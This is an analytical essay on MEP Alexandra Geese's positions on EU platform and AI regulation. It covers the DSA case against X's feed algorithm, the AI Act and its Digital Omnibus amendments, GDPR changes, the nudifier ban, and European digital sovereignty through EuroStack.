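Better evidence on causation comes from the United States, and it helps Geese's case. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties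 did not change measurably. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people had started following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. If the same is true in Europe, an order to change X's feed might protect new users but do little for existing ones. That would also be a reason to act early, as Geese wants.

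None of this shows intent. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Musk owned it. However, Prama and colleagues mention reports that X changed its algorithm in 2023 and July 2024 to promote Musk's posts, and Musk's account appeared most often in their test feeds. If the reports are right, X deliberately boosted a man who was campaigning for the AfD, which comes close to what Geese alleges. The internal documents that the Commission demanded in January 2025 might show whether X acted intentionally.

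Geese's case would be stronger without the word "deliberately", because she doesn't need to prove intent. Article 34 is about whether a service's design creates a risk to elections, whatever its owner intended. X could breach it with a ranking rule that nobody wrote to help the AfD, if it never properly assessed the rule's effect.

### American pressure and the charge of censorship

Geese thinks the Commission has held back on enforcement under pressure from Washington. In *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy* (2025), published the day after the fine, she points to trade threats linked to EU digital law, lobbying by US technology companies and the new US National Security Strategy, in which the US government warned of Europe's "civilizational erasure" and promised support for "patriotic" parties. She concludes that the US government wants to shift majorities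 in the EU until nobody can enforce the EU's platform laws, and that feeds which amplify the far right are a means to that end. She therefore sees tariff threats over the DSA as a way to protect political influence as well as profits.

Geese had also warned of visa threats against fact-checkers. On 23 December the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA, from entering the country, along with four people from organisations that work against online hate and disinformation.

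The pressure is real and the strategy's political aims are in writing, but the connection with the algorithms is mostly inference. Geese wrote that the document describes "what has been executed for years", but Donald Trump had been back in office for less than eleven months. X's feed already promoted conservative posts in the summer of 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. In the Global Witness test, Chinese-owned TikTok recommended an even larger share of pro-AfD content than X did, which an American strategy can't explain. The US government may simply like the feeds as they are.

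Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee see the DSA as a threat. Their July 2025 report called it censorship and argued that it affects Americans because large platforms tend to apply one set of content rules worldwide. ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation supporting X's appeal, makes the same argument in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). One of its lawyers, Adina Portaru, made a narrower argument about due process and proportionality in Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026).

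The usual reply, that the fine concerned transparency, is correct. X can comply without deleting posts or changing how it ranks them. This is why Alaphilippe wanted the Commission to publish the decision.

But the reply doesn't cover what Geese wants next. Her December handout calls for an investigation into why disinformation and "dehumanising content" spread further than journalism, with the aim of changing the mechanisms responsible. Much of that content is legal. If a regulator decides that certain lawful posts reach too many people, there is some basis for calling this censorship. Geese would answer that somebody already decides what spreads, and that the present system protects the freedom of "Musk, Zuckerberg and the Chinese government" to manipulate opinion. She also has a free-speech complaint against the platforms, and wants the Commission to investigate them for hiding posts about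 women's health and queer life. The two sides could probably come closest to agreement on rules that apply to every post regardless of content, such as giving engagement less weight in ranking.

### TikTok, Meta and the Democracy Shield

Geese's main example against TikTok was Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the presidential election after its first round in November 2024. According to Geese, networks of bots and influencers had promoted one candidate, and a feed that ranks posts by engagement is easy to manipulate this way because fake accounts can generate the engagement. That mechanism is plausible and requires no bad intent from TikTok. But she also said that TikTok had pushed down all other political content, "de facto censoring" the other candidates. A year later the Commission had still not finished its investigation, and she demanded that it do so quickly.

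The Commission became much more active in 2026, though mostly on other subjects. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, lists a preliminary finding on 10 July that Facebook and Instagram have addictive designs, and a €550 million fine on 20 July for the Chinese shopping platform AliExpress. That fine, more than four times the size of X's, was for failing to assess and reduce risks from illegal products.

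On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026). On 3 December the Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scam adverts, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

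Geese can claim some vindication, because the Commission is now taking the action she had asked for against engagement-based ranking. The Meta findings are preliminary and carry no fine yet, but they also make it harder to say that the Commission is simply afraid of American companies. However, the Commission has chosen cases about self-harm, fraud and illegal goods, where few people will defend the content. It has not yet reached a finding against a feed for its effect on an election.

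The Commission's separate plan for elections, the European Democracy Shield of November 2025, relies largely on a new centre where governments share information about foreign interference, and on support for fact-checkers and independent media. By contrast, four of the five demands Geese made in December 2025 were for the Commission to finish or open investigations under the DSA, and the fifth was for money for a European social platform. She would presumably consider the Shield inadequate unless platforms changed how their feeds rank posts, because fact-checkers correct posts one at a time while the ranking determines how many people see them.

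## The AI Act, the Digital Omnibus and dependence on foreign technology companies, 2021–2026

Geese played a smaller part in the AI Act than in the DSA. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Her colleagues Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky were the shadow rapporteurs for Greens/EFA, according to a letter to the Commission from Voss, Clune and colleagues (2025). Geese called the first draft too weak. She has since defended the finished law against attempts to loosen it and argued that Europe must also own more of the technology it regulates.

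### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for:

| Risk level | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions at work | Ban |
| High | Hiring, credit scoring, safety parts of machines | Strict duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Users must learn that AI is involved |
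| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

The AI Act is closer to what Geese wanted in 2020 than to what her committee then adopted, because the Act bans some uses of AI outright. It also treats credit scoring as high-risk.

General-purpose models don't fit into the table, because a company can build the same model into a homework helper or a hiring tool. Their makers therefore have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's rough test, reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 calculations to train. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training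 took more than 10^25 calculations. Its maker must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the word fragments in its training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments falls just below the lower threshold. One with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs 3.6 × 10^25 calculations and is subject to the strictest duties. Greens/EFA's *AI Act* said that the largest models would have to be "fully tested" before they entered the EU. That is roughly right, but the companies do the testing themselves.

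Geese's comments on these models are mostly about who controls them. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP* (2025), she said that values and ideologies are "deeply embedded" in large language models, and that because US companies control the technology, any shift in American values will reach European societies through it. A developer could change how a chatbot discusses immigration, for example, without most users noticing, but Geese gave no instance of this. The Act is only a partial remedy. It requires makers of the largest models to consider risks to democratic processes, but does not require anyone to make a chatbot politically balanced.

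She did not mention humans losing control of AI, or a catastrophe caused by AI, in that interview or in another with the same foundation in 2026. Van Sparrentak did speak of "dangerous risks to humanity" in Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, but did not say what they were.

### The Digital Omnibus and personal data

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. One proposal would amend the AI Act, and another would amend the GDPR and other data laws. Geese had opposed the plans a week earlier, when she signed Greens/EFA's *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), a letter about a leaked draft, as co-chair of her group's digital steering group. On the day the Commission published the proposals, she listed six objections in a press release, which she attached to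 her newsletter *Why this was a good AND bad week for digital sovereignty* (Geese, 2025).

Her first objection was to training AI on personal data. The newsletter states that users can currently object to this and that the Commission "wants to remove this option". That is wrong. Companies that train on personal data often rely on "legitimate interest", a GDPR legal ground that doesn't require consent. They must weigh their interest against people's rights, and under Article 21 a person can object, though a company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons. The Commission's proposed Article 88c, which the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) reproduces, would confirm that AI developers can use this ground. It would also require them to give people an "unconditional right to object", which on paper is stronger than the current right.

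EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) makes a better argument against the article, which is that it would make the right to object ineffective in practice. Facebook users at least know whom to contact. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* recounts that Meta agreed with the Irish data protection authority in 2025 to provide an easier objection form and a longer notice period before training on adults' public posts. But if a start-up copies someone's old forum posts from the web, that person probably doesn't know the start-up exists. Objecting after the training is also of limited use, because the company can't easily remove the posts from the model. In her press release, Geese acknowledged the safeguards but doubted that they would work, which was more accurate than what she wrote in her newsletter.

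She also warned that companies could train on sensitive information that people type into a chatbot. The Commission's text left room for this, as it would let developers keep some sensitive data, such as health details, that ended up in a training set despite efforts to avoid it. Developers would have to remove any such data they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in the model's answers. In the first half of 2026, the Cypriot presidency of the Council proposed that this exception should not cover data from prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

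Geese overstated the effect of the change when she said it "effectively legitimises" adverts aimed at people searching for medical help. The exception does not apply when a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, as it would for those adverts. The DSA also bans such targeting on platforms.

Her second objection concerned the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. For example, a data broker might know that user 48213 reads about diabetes and lives in Bonn, but be unable to find out the user's name. If it sold the record to a pharmacy chain that could match the number to a customer, the GDPR would apply to the pharmacy chain but perhaps not to the broker, even though the broker collected the data and chose the buyer. Geese pointed out that companies don't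 need a name to target someone. In this example, the broker could still arrange for user 48213 to see diabetes adverts.

The Commission said it was following the EU's highest court. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities disagreed, saying the change would narrow the definition further than the case law does. Even CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank study supported by technology companies and others, opposed the new definition, although it backed the rule on AI training.

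Geese did welcome the cookie reform. Websites would have to let people refuse tracking with one click, and could not ask again for six months. People could also set their choice once in the browser, and websites would have to respect it. But media services would not have to follow the browser setting, so it would not stop consent requests on news sites, where much of the tracking Geese campaigned against takes place.

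### Her objections to the AI Act changes

The Commission wanted to postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, by up to 16 months. Geese said it was giving in to "a small set of industry interests". But the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. Without standards, a bank has to guess what a regulator will accept as representative training data. The Greens/EFA letter makes the stronger point that a delay rewards companies that helped to slow the standards down. A delay also harms the people the law protects. For example, a woman whom a credit model rejects in early 2027 because she took parental leave will not have the new safeguards.

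The AI Act already allowed the use of sensitive data to correct bias in high-risk systems under strict conditions, and the Commission wanted to extend this to other systems. Geese objected, fearing a "wildcard" with little transparency. Her objection fits poorly with her earlier work, because the discrimination audits she wanted in 2020 would often need this kind of data. She could reasonably have asked for limits on who sees the data and when they must delete it.

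She warned of fundamental rights violations "without consequences" in real-world testing. The Act already lets companies test systems such as hiring software on real people if an authority approves the plan and, with some exceptions, the participants consent. The Commission proposed extending this rule to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Testers remain liable for damage, so "without consequences" is an exaggeration, but a machine can hurt people before they can withdraw consent.

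Her last objection was to easier rules for small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps". Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses, AI and the Amish* defines small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. Geese argued that the harm an AI system causes does not depend on the size of its maker. She is right, since a firm of 20 people can sell software that screens a million job applicants. But the easier rules mostly mean simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, and a small firm's hiring software still has to meet the high-risk requirements.

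### The case for simplification

The Commission mainly argued that its proposals would cut costs. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* reports an initial estimate that the data proposal could save at least €1 billion a year. Some of the savings would come from uncontroversial changes. For example, a company that suffers a cyberattack may currently have to report it under several laws, but could in future report it once.

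Geese wrote that people in the European digital industry describe the problem as a lack of investment and long-term certainty rather than data protection. Some of that industry disagrees. The European AI Forum (2026) complained on behalf of start-ups about uncertainty over what counts as personal data, the lack of a clear legal basis for AI training and differing national requirements. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study of companies, gives her position more support. It found that the AI Act itself was not the main obstacle, and that companies struggled most with overlaps between it and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices. This is a stronger argument for removing duplicate rules, which Geese also says she wants, than for delaying the Act.

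She also said that the omnibus would mainly benefit American and Chinese companies. They have far more users, and so more data to train on. But Meta already trains on Europeans' posts, after two years of talks between the Irish regulator and leading technology companies. A start-up doesn't have the resources for such long talks, so it would gain more than Meta from a clear rule, provided it could get the data.

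### The AI deal and the nudifier ban

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI proposal on 7 May 2026. MEPs approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The new rules have been in force since July. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products. The law also allows wider use of sensitive data to correct bias where "strictly necessary", and extends the relief to small mid-caps. Geese therefore lost on the delay, bias correction and smaller firms.

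Her group won a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's plan had not included one. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026) credits the group's own initiative. Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* notes that the idea became urgent after the scandal over Grok, which had undressed people in photos for users of X. The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer systems that are meant for either purpose or lack adequate safeguards against it, and organisations and professionals may not use AI to make such images. The AI Act's duties do not apply to people who use AI privately. The ban still goes further than the DSA, which requires X to assess and reduce the risk on its platform.

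The Greens had mixed views of the result. In the plenary debate the day before the vote, Greens/EFA and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and did not need to reopen the AI Act, though they welcomed the ban (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban*, published after the vote, van Sparrentak called the outcome a "Green win" and said the group had kept deregulation "to a minimum". The group did not quote Geese or say how its members had voted. Van Sparrentak's verdict is generous, because people will wait 16 months longer for protection from unfair hiring and credit software. But much of the opposition came from MEPs who wanted more deregulation, so her group was unlikely to get a better deal.

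### Where the data proposal stands

The GDPR changes are still a proposal. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so Geese has won that argument for now. They also kept the rule that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, which the privacy group noyb calls "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026). Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that they dropped the duty on browsers. That weakens the reform Geese had welcomed.

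The right to object may have become weaker too. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported that a draft from early October contained a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. If this replaces the Commission's unconditional right, companies could again refuse some objections. Geese's warning would then describe the Council's text somewhat more accurately than the text she was criticising.

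Parliament is divided. Two MEPs jointly lead its work. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogues can begin only after that.

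### Power over infrastructure and EuroStack

Geese's objections to the omnibus rest on a broader argument about power. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform*, she said that whoever controls digital infrastructure "also wields economic and political power". She named cloud services, app stores, AI models and chips among Europe's dependencies. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and US law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in Europe. Apple and Google can remove an app from most phones. A government that controls chip exports can decide who gets to train large models.

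A law such as the DSA can forbid a company from misusing this leverage, but it is less effective if the company's government threatens tariffs whenever Europe enforces it. Europe could enforce it more confidently if hospitals and ministries could switch to other providers. Geese therefore says that regulation is necessary but not enough, and also wants public investment and procurement.

EuroStack, the initiative she co-founded, applies this to the whole "stack", from chips, networks and cloud services to software, data and AI applications. It aims to create European alternatives at as many levels as possible and to connect them better. In her newsletter, Geese asked for European social networks, procurement rules that favour European companies, and a law on which clouds are secure enough for sensitive data. She criticised the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, for considering European labels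 for American products, which she called "sovereignty-washing". Her party, the German Greens, seems to share her interest in procurement. Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026), on the party's congress in December, mentions the state as a major customer for AI in its headline.

Cost is an obvious objection. Suppose a city can buy cloud services from an American company for €10 million a year or from a European one for €12 million. The extra €2 million buys some protection against a cut-off or a foreign demand for data. If enough cities choose the European company, it can spread the cost of its data centres over more customers and lower its price, but otherwise the cities pay extra every year. Geese gave no price for her plans in the interview, though the question allowed her an unlimited budget. She has suggested sources of private money, including a European capital markets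 union and tougher online advertising rules meant to reduce the share of advertisers' spending that goes to Google and Meta. But the publishers who gained from this might not invest the money in chips or cloud services.

A preference for European suppliers is also protectionist. It can shield a poor product from competition, and the United States might retaliate. Geese replies that the aim is "not to create digital silos" and that Europe should not let itself be blackmailed. Such a preference is easiest to justify for sensitive data, where the supplier's nationality affects the risk, and much harder to justify for ordinary office software.

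Blankertz (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing in *Digitale Souveränität* that the EU's plans copy Donald Trump's belief in the right of the strongest and even deepen dependence. This is plausible, because if Europe subsidises data centres and fills them with American chips, it will still depend on American companies, for chips rather than data centres.

### Should Europe build its own frontier models?

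Geese advises Europe to support open-source technology and concentrate on AI for particular sectors, such as industry, healthcare, transport and energy, rather than play "catch-up with US corporations in the field of generative AI". In 2025 she also favoured smaller language models because they use less energy.

There are good reasons for this view. A turbine manufacturer has years of sensor readings that are not on the internet, so American chatbots have not been trained on them. A small model trained on those readings could predict faults cheaply. Europe would also have to pay to catch up again with every new generation of models, because the leaders keep advancing.

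But general models are also advancing quickly and increasingly do work that used to need specialised software. A hospital group might spend two years building a model for medical records and then find that the latest general model reads them better. Many specialised models are themselves general models with extra training, so Europe would still depend on whoever makes the original. Open models help, since nobody can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded, but the maker can still decide not to release the next one.

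In September 2026 the German Greens were still discussing whether Europe needs a frontier model, meaning one that can compete with the best in the world. GRÜN DIGITAL's *Online-Fachgespräch zu „KI made in Europe“* (2026), which announced the debate, noted that the most capable models come mainly from the United States and China. Geese has strongly supported a European network of supercomputers and "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Europe could use these for many small models, but they would also be a start if it later decided to build a frontier model.

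Her advice suits industrial AI better than chatbots. If language models reflect the values of the people who make them, as she believes, a European model for turbines won't change the answers Europeans get when they ask a chatbot about an election. To change those answers, Europe would need a general model good enough that people choose it.
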